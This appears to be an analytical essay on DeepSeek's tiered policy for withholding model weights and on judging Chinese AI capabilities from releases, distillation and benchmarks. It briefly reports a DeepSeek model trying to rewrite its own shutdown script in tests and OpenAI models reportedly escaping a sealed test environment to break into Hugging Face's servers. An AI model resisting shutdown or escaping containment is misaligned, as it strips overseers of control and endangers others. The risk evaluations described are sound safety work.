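On the evening of 3 December, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its internal framework for managing serious risks from its models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account. The company repeated its commitment to open weights, which it believes speed up research and let outsiders check how a model behaves. It also stated for the first time when it would withhold weights.

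DeepSeek will approve each model separately for its hosted service and for download, so a model on its website and API will not automatically be released as open weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). The company can filter requests to a hosted model or withdraw it, but it loses that control once people have downloaded the weights.

Before a release, DeepSeek evaluates the model in four risk areas:

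- Cyberattacks, especially large-scale ones.
- Chemical and biological risks, meaning that the model makes it easier to design, obtain or use a weapon.
- Harmful manipulation, in which the model persuades or deceives large numbers of people, or a few very influential ones.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model. The examples given by 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, include copying itself, resisting changes to its goals and building other AI systems on its own.

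In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. It also compares the model with the strongest open models and with the leading models that companies offer through controlled interfaces. The comparison gives the model a level:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
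|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open model | the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | at or above the strongest open model, but below the leading models | a red-line analysis, strict mitigation, testing without server-side filters, and approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | at or above the leading models | a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and approval from the ethics committee |

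DeepSeek rates each area separately and ignores the model's overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). If a model were L1 in biology and L3 in hacking, DeepSeek would keep the weights private because of the hacking rating alone, unless it found a safety margin.

The reasoning behind L1 is that a model weaker than those already available gives attackers little new. If criminals can already download a model that writes working attacks, a second model that does so less reliably hardly helps them.

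For L2 and L3, DeepSeek checks how close the model comes to a red line, a level of danger it won't accept. It based its red lines on a framework from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, counts five red lines across the four areas. The framework defines each red line by where a model runs, who poses the threat and what abilities the model would give them. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so outsiders can't work out in advance which models would pass.

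Testing a model without filters can change the results considerably. DeepSeek hired Concordia AI to evaluate the August version of V4 Pro, and Concordia published its findings on 25 November. According to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release and considers releasing the model in stages.

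DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, security, legal and product, and can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The company also keeps the staff who evaluate a model independent of those who manage its release. But some people who approve a release may benefit from it. Liu questions whether companies will follow such commitments when safety conflicts with profit.

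If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

It is unclear whether the policy still stands as written. On 4 December, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, though others had saved copies. DeepSeek may have been revising it or may have had second thoughts about publishing it.

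### What outsiders can infer from a release

A published model still sets a lower bound on what DeepSeek can do, however the committee rated it, but the policy makes the model's weaknesses less reliable evidence of the company's limits. Before December, an analyst who found DeepSeek's newest model poor at hacking had some reason to think the company had nothing much better, because it had consistently published its main models. Now DeepSeek may release a model partly because it is poor at hacking, while keeping a better one on its own servers. A low score could also mean DeepSeek removed the ability before release.

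| What outsiders see | What could explain it under the policy |
|---|---|
| Weights weaker than the best open model in all four areas | DeepSeek rated the model L1, and may or may not have a stronger one |
| Weights as good as the best open model in some area, but behind the leading models | the model was L2, and the committee approved it |
| Weights as good as the leading models in some area | DeepSeek found a safety margin, or underestimated the model |
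| A hosted model without weights | the model is waiting for approval or failed to get it, or DeepSeek wants the API revenue |
| No new model at all | DeepSeek has nothing ready, considers the model too risky even to host, or uses it only internally |

DeepSeek has promised to add a statement to each model card that names the risk areas it tested, summarises the results and explains why it released the model. Outsiders could then rerun the tests on the published weights to see whether the company's account is plausible. They can't do this for a model that DeepSeek withholds. ChinaTechNews also points out that the company hasn't committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses.

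A model's level can also change while the model stays the same, because DeepSeek rates it against other companies' models. DeepSeek's August update to V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, while GLM-5.2, then Z.ai's best open model, scored 77.2%. If DeepSeek had applied its December policy using only this test and Z.ai's models, the update would have been at least L2. About two weeks later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5%, and the same update would have dropped to L1. Each company ran its own tests, and a 1.2-point difference is too small to show which model is better, so the rating would have depended partly on luck.

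Analysts should be careful about inferring why a developer released a model late. If DeepSeek withholds a model in March and publishes it in June, it may have made the model safer in between, or it may have published the same files after a rival released a stronger model.

The boundary between L2 and L3 depends on which models DeepSeek counts as leading. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws. CAISI had measured 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for the restricted Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 would therefore be L3 if compared with GPT-5.5 but L2 if compared with Mythos Preview. Companies have started to restrict access to their best hacking models, so similar cases will probably recur.

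### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Almost four months before DeepSeek published its policy, Z.ai delayed releasing a model's weights because of the model's hacking ability. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights at the end of the month, after two weeks of safety testing with outside partners. During those two weeks, an analyst who looked only at downloadable models would have judged Z.ai by GLM-5.2, whose ExploitBench score was less than half of GLM-5.3's.

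The delay itself suggested that the model could hack. Z.ai had told the public that the model existed and why it was holding the weights, and a company seldom has a reason to delay a model over a hacking ability that the model lacks. It might do so for publicity, but the release soon allowed outsiders to check. Epoch AI's October test, in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into attacks, showed that the published model was still good at hacking, so the delay had only postponed the evidence by two weeks.

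Removing an ability before release distorts the evidence more. Moonshot cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights, and outsiders can't tell from the weights how well the model could otherwise have hacked. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also recently announced steps to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. As more companies do this, hacking scores will become a less reliable guide to what Chinese developers can do, while scores in mathematics or ordinary programming may change much less.

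Subscribers got Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.4, before the promised "safety hardening" of its weights. Evaluators could therefore estimate the hardening's effect by running the same hacking tests on the hosted model in November and on the weights later, although filters on Z.ai's servers might lower the November scores.

### Tiered control in China

DeepSeek's policy is voluntary. People in China are also debating whether the state should impose its own tiers. Developers could keep publishing ordinary models, but the most capable ones would either need a review or have to stay closed. Cheung and Wang see signs that Beijing is moving towards such a system.

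In 2023, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had already proposed permits for risky AI. Its *Model Artificial Intelligence Law*, a draft without legal force, would have required them only for products and services on a "negative list." China's binding rules on generative AI, from the same year, mainly cover services offered to the Chinese public and exempt research that isn't offered to the public. A state review of weights before publication would therefore go well beyond those rules.

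China's Commerce Ministry, which helps run the country's export controls, has reportedly met with AI developers. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. It could try to do the same with the weights of strong models, though it isn't obvious that a free upload counts as an export. The meetings are weak evidence of a coming ban, because officials also consult companies to understand an industry, or while considering rules that they later drop.

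There are several reasons to expect a crackdown:

- A hacking model that anyone can download also threatens Chinese banks, ministries and power companies.
- Chinese open models are getting better, which weakens the Zhipu engineer's case that publishing them changes little for China's security.
- Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek all announced precautions within about four months. They may have been responding to official pressure or trying to get ahead of new rules. It is also possible that their models simply became dangerous at about the same time.

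There are also good reasons to doubt it. With a broad ban, Beijing would lose the benefits it gets from open models and find it harder to keep its promise of access to AI for poorer countries. Company policies like DeepSeek's also reduce the need for a law, since they already deal with the most dangerous models. And Chinese companies are still releasing open models. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek posted its policy, TechNode listed the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a small open model from Alibaba, among its latest stories.

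Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max, its flagship from the same generation, closed. Commercial motives can explain that choice, but the result looks much like tiered control. A formal tiered system seems more likely than a general ban, because it would let Beijing keep most of the benefits of open models while restricting the few that worry it. Foreign analysts could then still download plenty of Chinese models, but they would learn less from them about the best Chinese systems.

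### When silence is a sign of weakness

Economists have studied a similar problem in which sellers know how good their product is and buyers don't. The standard argument comes from Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). They assume that a seller can stay silent but can't lie, and that proving the product's quality costs nothing.

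In a hypothetical example, five developers' best models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. Outsiders know the five scores but not which developer has which, and every developer wants outsiders to rate it highly. If all five stay silent, outsiders estimate each at the average, 60. The developers at 80 and 100 then do better by publishing. The average of the silent ones falls to 40, so the developer at 60 publishes too. That lowers the average to 30, so the developer at 40 publishes. Only the developer at 20 is still silent, and outsiders can work out its score.

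The chain stops partway when publishing is costly. Suppose publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 25 points, perhaps in lost API revenue. The developer at 100 publishes, because a net 75 is better than the average of 60. The average of the others falls to 50, so the developer at 80 publishes for a net 55. The remaining three average 40, and the developer at 60 would get only 35 by publishing, so it stays silent. Outsiders can conclude that a silent developer is at 60 or below, but not that it is at 20.

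In that example, the weaker developers are still the ones that stay silent, because every developer loses the same amount by publishing. Under DeepSeek's policy, the loss is largest for the strongest models. If a rule stops the developers at 80 and 100 from publishing, silence is no longer evidence of weakness. A weak developer might even stay silent so that people suspect its model is too dangerous to release.

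Open weights are unusually convincing evidence of a developer's strength because anyone can test them, but a developer can also let trusted evaluators use its model or publish results that outsiders can check. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts showed what an unreleased model could do without giving anyone access to it. If a company that likes publicity offers no demonstration, that is better evidence of weakness than missing weights alone.

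States may not want their capabilities recognised. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2020) study why governments show some secret military capabilities to their rivals and hide others. Revealing a capability may deter a rival, but it also gives the rival a chance to prepare a defence. They argue that the choice depends largely on how well the rival could respond and on whether the government has other ways to achieve the same goal. A capability that is easy to counter and hard to replace is a good candidate for secrecy.

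Hacking ability often fits that description. If a government has a model that finds unknown flaws in a common browser, publishing the model lets defenders find and fix the same flaws. The government then loses attacks it might have saved for a crisis. It loses much less if its rivals already have an equally good model, because they could find the flaws anyway. Secrecy is therefore most attractive to a country that is ahead. Green and Long's argument is about governments, though. A start-up that needs customers may choose differently unless its government intervenes.

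### How much silence should change an estimate

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on a developer's release policy. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has a hacking model as good as the world's best. Months pass, and the developer doesn't publish one. Call the original probability p, and let q be the chance that the developer would have published such a model by now if it had one. A developer without such a model can't publish it, so by Bayes' rule the new probability is

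p (1 − q) / (1 − p q)

If the developer publishes 90% of such models, the absence of a release lowers the probability that the model exists from 30% to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%, and the analyst can be fairly confident that it doesn't exist. If the developer publishes 20% of them, the probability falls only to 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26%, so the absence of a release is very weak evidence.

The analyst usually doesn't know q. If 90% and 20% seem equally likely, the average is 55%, and the probability after silence is about 16%. That figure depends mostly on a guess about the developer's policy, so more benchmark scores from older models would do little to improve it.

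The length of a silence also matters, because safety testing delays publication. A developer might eventually publish 90% of its best hacking models, but only a third of those in the first month. After one month of silence, q is 30%, and the probability that the developer has such a model is still about 23%. It would fall towards 4% only as the usual testing period passed. Postponed training can also explain a long silence. Liu reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January to improve its safeguards, so that generation will probably appear later than originally scheduled.

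So far the example treats a weaker release and no release as the same thing, since in both cases no top hacking model appears. Separating them can change the conclusion. Suppose the developer would behave as follows:

| What the developer publishes | If it has a top hacking model | If it doesn't | Chance that it has one, given what it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top hacking model | 20% | 0% | 100% |
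| A weaker model, or a trimmed version | 50% | 80% | 21% |
| Nothing | 30% | 20% | 39% |

A weaker release lowers the analyst's estimate from 30% to 21%. Complete silence raises it to 39%, because in this example a developer with a dangerous model is more likely to publish nothing than a developer without one. An analyst who always took silence as a sign of weakness would wrongly lower the estimate.

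A high q was reasonable for DeepSeek before December 2026, because the company had published its main models under a permissive licence. The new policy lowers q for models that reach L3 in hacking, but nobody can yet say by how much, because DeepSeek has no record of decisions under it. The policy changes little for L1 models, so the absence of an ordinary new release still suggests that DeepSeek has nothing ready. Analysts will therefore learn more from the first L3 decision that becomes public than from the policy document, especially if DeepSeek offers the model as a service and they can test what it withheld.

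## From one company's release to a country's frontier

A complete picture of DeepSeek would still cover only one Chinese company. A rival government usually cares more about the best system any organisation in the country could deploy. That system may belong to the army or to a DeepSeek competitor that publishes nothing.

### The best of several developers

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) counts seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai). Which of them leads changes often. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that by the following May, the most capable Chinese model CAISI had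 assessed was DeepSeek V4 Pro. By July, the lead had passed to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and then to Moonshot's Kimi K3. An analyst who followed only one of these companies would have underestimated China's capabilities for much of the year.

Having several developers also keeps the public evidence fresh. Suppose n equally good companies each release a model every Δ months, at unrelated times. The newest release is then on average

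Δ / (n + 1)

months old. With a release every three months, that is 1.5 months for one company and half a month for five. If every company also holds a finished model for a month before releasing it, the country's best public model trails its best internal one by about 1.5 months on average, compared with 2.5 for a single company. Real companies aren't equally good, so the benefit is smaller than this.

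The highest score in a group of models tends to overstate the winner's ability, because the winner probably got there partly by luck. If seven models all have a true score of 60, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the seven scores will average about 64. An analyst can correct for this by testing the winner again on fresh questions.

The strongest model may also differ from skill to skill. For hacking, the model to consider in September 2026 was GLM-5.3, which CAISI called the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled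 tests, researchers say* (2026).

### Closed products and state systems

Closed commercial models can raise the estimate further. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max had a self-reported score of 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, eight points above the open Kimi K3. Remler's list of seven omits ByteDance, which sells its closed Doubao models to a great many people, so an assessment limited to that list could miss a leading system.

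Government and military systems are much harder to judge. Cheung and Wang point out that an agency with the weights can fine-tune a model on classified data without outsiders knowing. Chinese agencies may not need to wait for a release. Remler cites a 2017 law that requires every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work, and AI rules that give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. He concedes that practical obstacles slow the military's adoption of commercial technology.

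It is unclear how much secret data would improve a model's hacking ability. A military hacking unit has records of real intrusions and knows of unpublished flaws, and both could be turned into excellent training tasks. But OpenAI gained almost nothing from training gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, while Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on browser exploits with a large post-training programme. A military unit would probably need a programme closer to Z.ai's, along with the chips and engineers to run it.

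A country's capabilities depend on its specialists as well as its models. Zhipu tested GLM-5.3 with two universities and several Chinese security companies, and reported 2,436 verified flaws in 269 major software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The total doesn't show how many flaws the model would have found without the specialists. For a national estimate, though, the joint result may be more relevant, because a government could assemble the same kind of team.

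### Why the method works for China and fails for the United States

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai release the weights of their flagship models, and Alibaba sometimes does, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't. In a joint report in November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete with the Chinese models on price and performance.

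An observer who judged each country only by its downloadable weights, using gpt-oss-120b for the United States and Kimi K3.1 Pro for China, would wrongly conclude that China led by about a year and a half. OpenAI's closed models had passed the level of gpt-oss-120b by the end of January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights. Using newer American open models would shrink the error, but not by enough to make the method usable.

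Nobody could have predicted the hacking abilities of other OpenAI models from American open-weight releases, either. Without hints, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack that the company set it. In July 2026, other OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's servers, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

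A sensible comparison is between Chinese open models and American closed ones. American developers switch off their filters for hacking tests by CAISI, a US government body, but probably wouldn't for a Chinese agency, so American officials have better evidence about both sides.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation is the main reason a release might make a country look more capable than it would be on its own. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, some of K3's ability comes from Anthropic's work, and a lab without access to American models might not have built as capable a model.

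In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That same month, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The White House made its own accusations in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

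On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which model each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

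The House committees agreed in their report of 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. They found that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and added that American firms help supply the training data for Chinese models.

China has given two different replies. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and TechRadar quotes it as saying that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report of November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is indeed standard, and Meta, for example, used its large Behemoth model to teach the smaller Llama 4 models. But Meta owned Behemoth, and the officials' defence doesn't address the alleged false accounts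 or how much the Chinese models gained.

People close to the industry disagree about that gain. In the Reuters report, an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution wrote that Kimi K3 "puts to rest" the idea that Chinese models are good just because of distillation, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also thought distillation could not explain K3's performance. His view deserves extra weight because OpenAI is one of the companies that complain about distillation.

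If each of the 16 million reported exchanges with Claude produced 2,000 tokens, the three companies collected about 32 billion tokens between them. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens in the first stage alone, about a thousand times as many. The exchanges could therefore have supplied only a tiny part of the text a model learns from. They could still have mattered a great deal in post-training, where a much smaller number of good examples can teach a model to reason or work as an agent.

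Distillation could therefore explain some of the later gains, but not how Chinese companies learned to train very large base models. The public figures are not enough to support calling it "the core" of their strategy. The agencies may have secret evidence, but even a full log of the requests would show only which answers the companies took from American models. Measuring how much those answers helped would require training the same model without them.

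### Kimi K3's hacking scores as evidence of distillation

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In The Decoder's view, the joint British and American hacking test supported such accusations. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of how to build an exploit. A model trained on them could match Claude at programming but fall far behind it at hacking, much as K3 seemed to.

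Moonshot would have had little time to use Fable 5's answers in training K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and Moonshot opened K3 as a service 37 days later. Moonshot could have used the answers in the last weeks of post-training, but surely not in the first stage of training a 2.8-trillion-weight model. It could have used answers from older Claude models for longer.

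K3's weakness at hacking is also smaller than it looks. GPT-5.5, which is roughly equal to K3 in general ability, scored only nine points higher on ExploitBench. The two scores come from different tests, and GLM-5.2 scored nearly three points higher on the joint test than on CAISI's, so the real difference may be about twelve points. K3's supposed lack of training in hacking has to explain only that difference, which is equivalent to 70 to 90 points on CAISI's ability scale, or one to one and a half months of progress at the American frontier's rate in the spring.

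Chinese open models also do worse on long agent tasks that no safety filter would block. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16 points below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which tests models on rewriting ordinary command-line tools. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open models sometimes lack some of the ability to generalise that distinguishes closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't neutral, but AISI's tests do show a wider gap on long attacks than on short tasks. Distillation might also cause that gap, if a model learns to imitate good answers without learning to recover from its own mistakes, but that would be a general weakness of imitation, unrelated to Anthropic's filters.

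GLM-5.3 is the case that fits The Decoder's explanation least well. The three US agencies also accuse its developer, Z.ai, of distillation, yet by Z.ai's own count the model scored 54% on ExploitBench only a month after K3's launch. Z.ai attributes the gain to reinforcement learning, which doesn't require another model's answers. And by the autumn, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. If K3 was weak at hacking because it couldn't learn the skill from Claude's answers, both companies quickly found another way to train for it.

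K3's hacking scores are therefore very weak evidence of distillation, because they would look much the same if Moonshot had spent less effort on hacking than on coding. Anthropic's records of who sent which requests are far better evidence, but outsiders haven't seen them.

### When borrowed ability counts

A bank that fears an attack should count all of a model's ability, because an exploit works just as well regardless of whose answers the model was trained on. The model's weights will also keep working if American companies later cut off every Chinese account.

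The effect of such a cut-off depends on how fast Chinese labs would improve without answers from American models. If, to use invented numbers, they gained 40 points a month on CAISI's scale while the American frontier gained 58, the gap would grow by 216 points in a year, or nearly four months of progress at the American rate. Nobody knows the real figure for Chinese labs, but it could be close to 58 if their models now learn mostly from graders and simulated workspaces.

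A Chinese lab that only imitates leading models can't take the lead, because it will stay behind by at least the time it takes to collect their answers, train on them and release a model. If a model beats every available teacher (a model whose answers it could have trained on) at some skill, imitating a single teacher can't fully explain the result. K3 did this on one leaderboard for front-end web programming, where it was the first Chinese model to rank first, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot might have combined lessons from several teachers, but combining them well would itself take skill.

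Subtracting everything borrowed would also leave both China and the United States with very little. Chinese labs use American chips, buy American training data and reuse one another's designs. Many American companies build products on Chinese weights. Chatham House cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. It makes more sense to ask what a country would lose if it no longer had access to one particular source.

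### Has China caught up?

In a July report titled *China has caught up in frontier AI*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had cut the gap from 6–8 months to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 trailed only the newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of the disagreement comes from which American release the lag is measured from. K3 was roughly level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released 84 days before K3's launch, and behind Fable 5, released 37 days before it. The American frontier must have passed K3's level between those two releases, so the lag at launch was between five and twelve weeks. Fedasiuk's phrase fits the lower end of that range, but it describes one company at its best, on a general index that relies mostly on public tests. In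 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a senior fellow there, called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model but contrasted Moonshot's claim of near-parity with the joint hacking test.

Two Chinese founders have described a larger gap. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek reportedly said China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind, and Tang Jie of Zhipu doubted that the gap had narrowed. Both spoke before K3 and GLM-5.3 came out. Cheung and Wang cite a GitHub page for Liang's remark, and anyone can post files on GitHub, so even the wording is uncertain.

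The 5% is at least believable, because the largest Chinese technology companies invested no more than about 11% as much in AI in 2025 as their American counterparts. A twentyfold shortage would produce Liang's two years if only computing power mattered and the American total grew about 4.5-fold each year, since 4.5 × 4.5 is about 20.

But a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. The first stage of DeepSeek V4 Pro's training took about 10²⁵ operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them could finish that stage in about a month. A country with a twentieth of America's computing power can still do this, but it can run far fewer experiments and far fewer copies of the finished model. If the United States and China used the same share of their chips to run the same model, the United States could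 run twenty copies for every Chinese one.

The shortage is therefore better evidence of how much a country can do with its best model than of how good that model is. Both matter to a government that expects an AI-assisted hacking campaign or wants to know who can automate more research. Tang may be right about total capability even though Chinese models have narrowed the gap on public tests.

Counting only the chips inside China may also make the shortage look worse than it is. Kratsios says that Moonshot obtained restricted Nvidia chips directly and through data centres in Thailand, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Liang's figure could easily leave out rented chips, smuggled chips and American chips that Chinese companies use legally abroad.

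On present evidence, China hasn't caught up. Its best released models trail by a few months, its best internal ones probably by somewhat more, and its total computing power by much more. Anyone who takes "two years behind" to describe the models would greatly overestimate how far they trail.

### What governments do with the results

CAISI plots the ability scores of leading American and Chinese models against time and draws a trend line for each country. The chart in UK AISI / CAISI's assessment of K3 is captioned as a preliminary comparison of "the most capable U.S. and PRC models". K3's position has a wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

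The two national lines show only models that the evaluators could test. They leave out unreleased systems on both sides and anything a military has built, so they don't measure either country's full capability. The Chinese line can also shift with a single release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 22 days after the K3 assessment came out. The difference between the two models' ExploitBench scores is worth about 160 points on CAISI's scale, or nearly three months of progress at the spring rate. The July line was therefore too low to be the limit of Chinese hacking ability even before the end of August.

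Politicians have drawn bolder, opposing conclusions. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented NIST's test of DeepSeek models in September 2025 as proof of American dominance. Ten months later, after K3's launch, David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race and used the warning to argue for light regulation. Lutnick relied on results from one company's models and Sacks largely on public rankings of one model, and neither had evidence about the best system in China.

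The House committees overreached more subtly. They wrote that the assumption that Chinese models "remain safely six months behind" no longer holds in cybersecurity, citing GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model from five months earlier. That was weak evidence against "six months", since the lag had stayed much the same. The committees had a better case against the word "safely", because the models on both sides had become more dangerous.

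Remler wants governments to concentrate on what Chinese models can do, regardless of which country is ahead. He argues that ranking China against the United States makes policymakers complacent when the American lead is growing and defeatist when it is shrinking. Chatham House similarly objects that the argument over who is winning distracts from governing what the systems do. Open-weight releases suit this approach because the lower bound they give on capability is enough to show that a danger exists. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether a downloadable model can break into its network, and a better American model doesn't make the hospital any safer.

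Remler's main proposal is for the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published only three assessments, weeks or months late. In a later article for Just Security, Remler recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The joint assessment of K3 took seven days.

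Politics can also affect which results are published. In August Khanna (2026), writing for the Democrats on the House China committee, asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also complained that the centre had no permanent leader and that its previous head had lost the job after four days. A fixed publication deadline would make it harder for officials to withhold an embarrassing result.

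Three days is very little time for a good test, however. Evaluators have to get the model running properly, find the right prompts and repeat long agent tasks. K3 was available as a hosted service on 16 July, but its weights were not public until 27 July, so a three-day assessment starting at launch would have had to rely on the hosted model. A rushed test will usually underestimate the model's capabilities, and it will miss what further training adds. V4 Pro's DeepSWE score rose so much between April and August that an April assessment would have been badly out of date by August.

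A 72-hour assessment could still show defenders that a model can already do something dangerous. It couldn't rule out other dangerous capabilities, and it would be a poor basis for a claim about China. Remler also suggests a report on the whole Chinese AI industry every six months and a classified testing programme at the Department of Energy. Those are better suited to a national estimate because the staff could compare all the developers, include closed products and draw on intelligence about chips and military systems.
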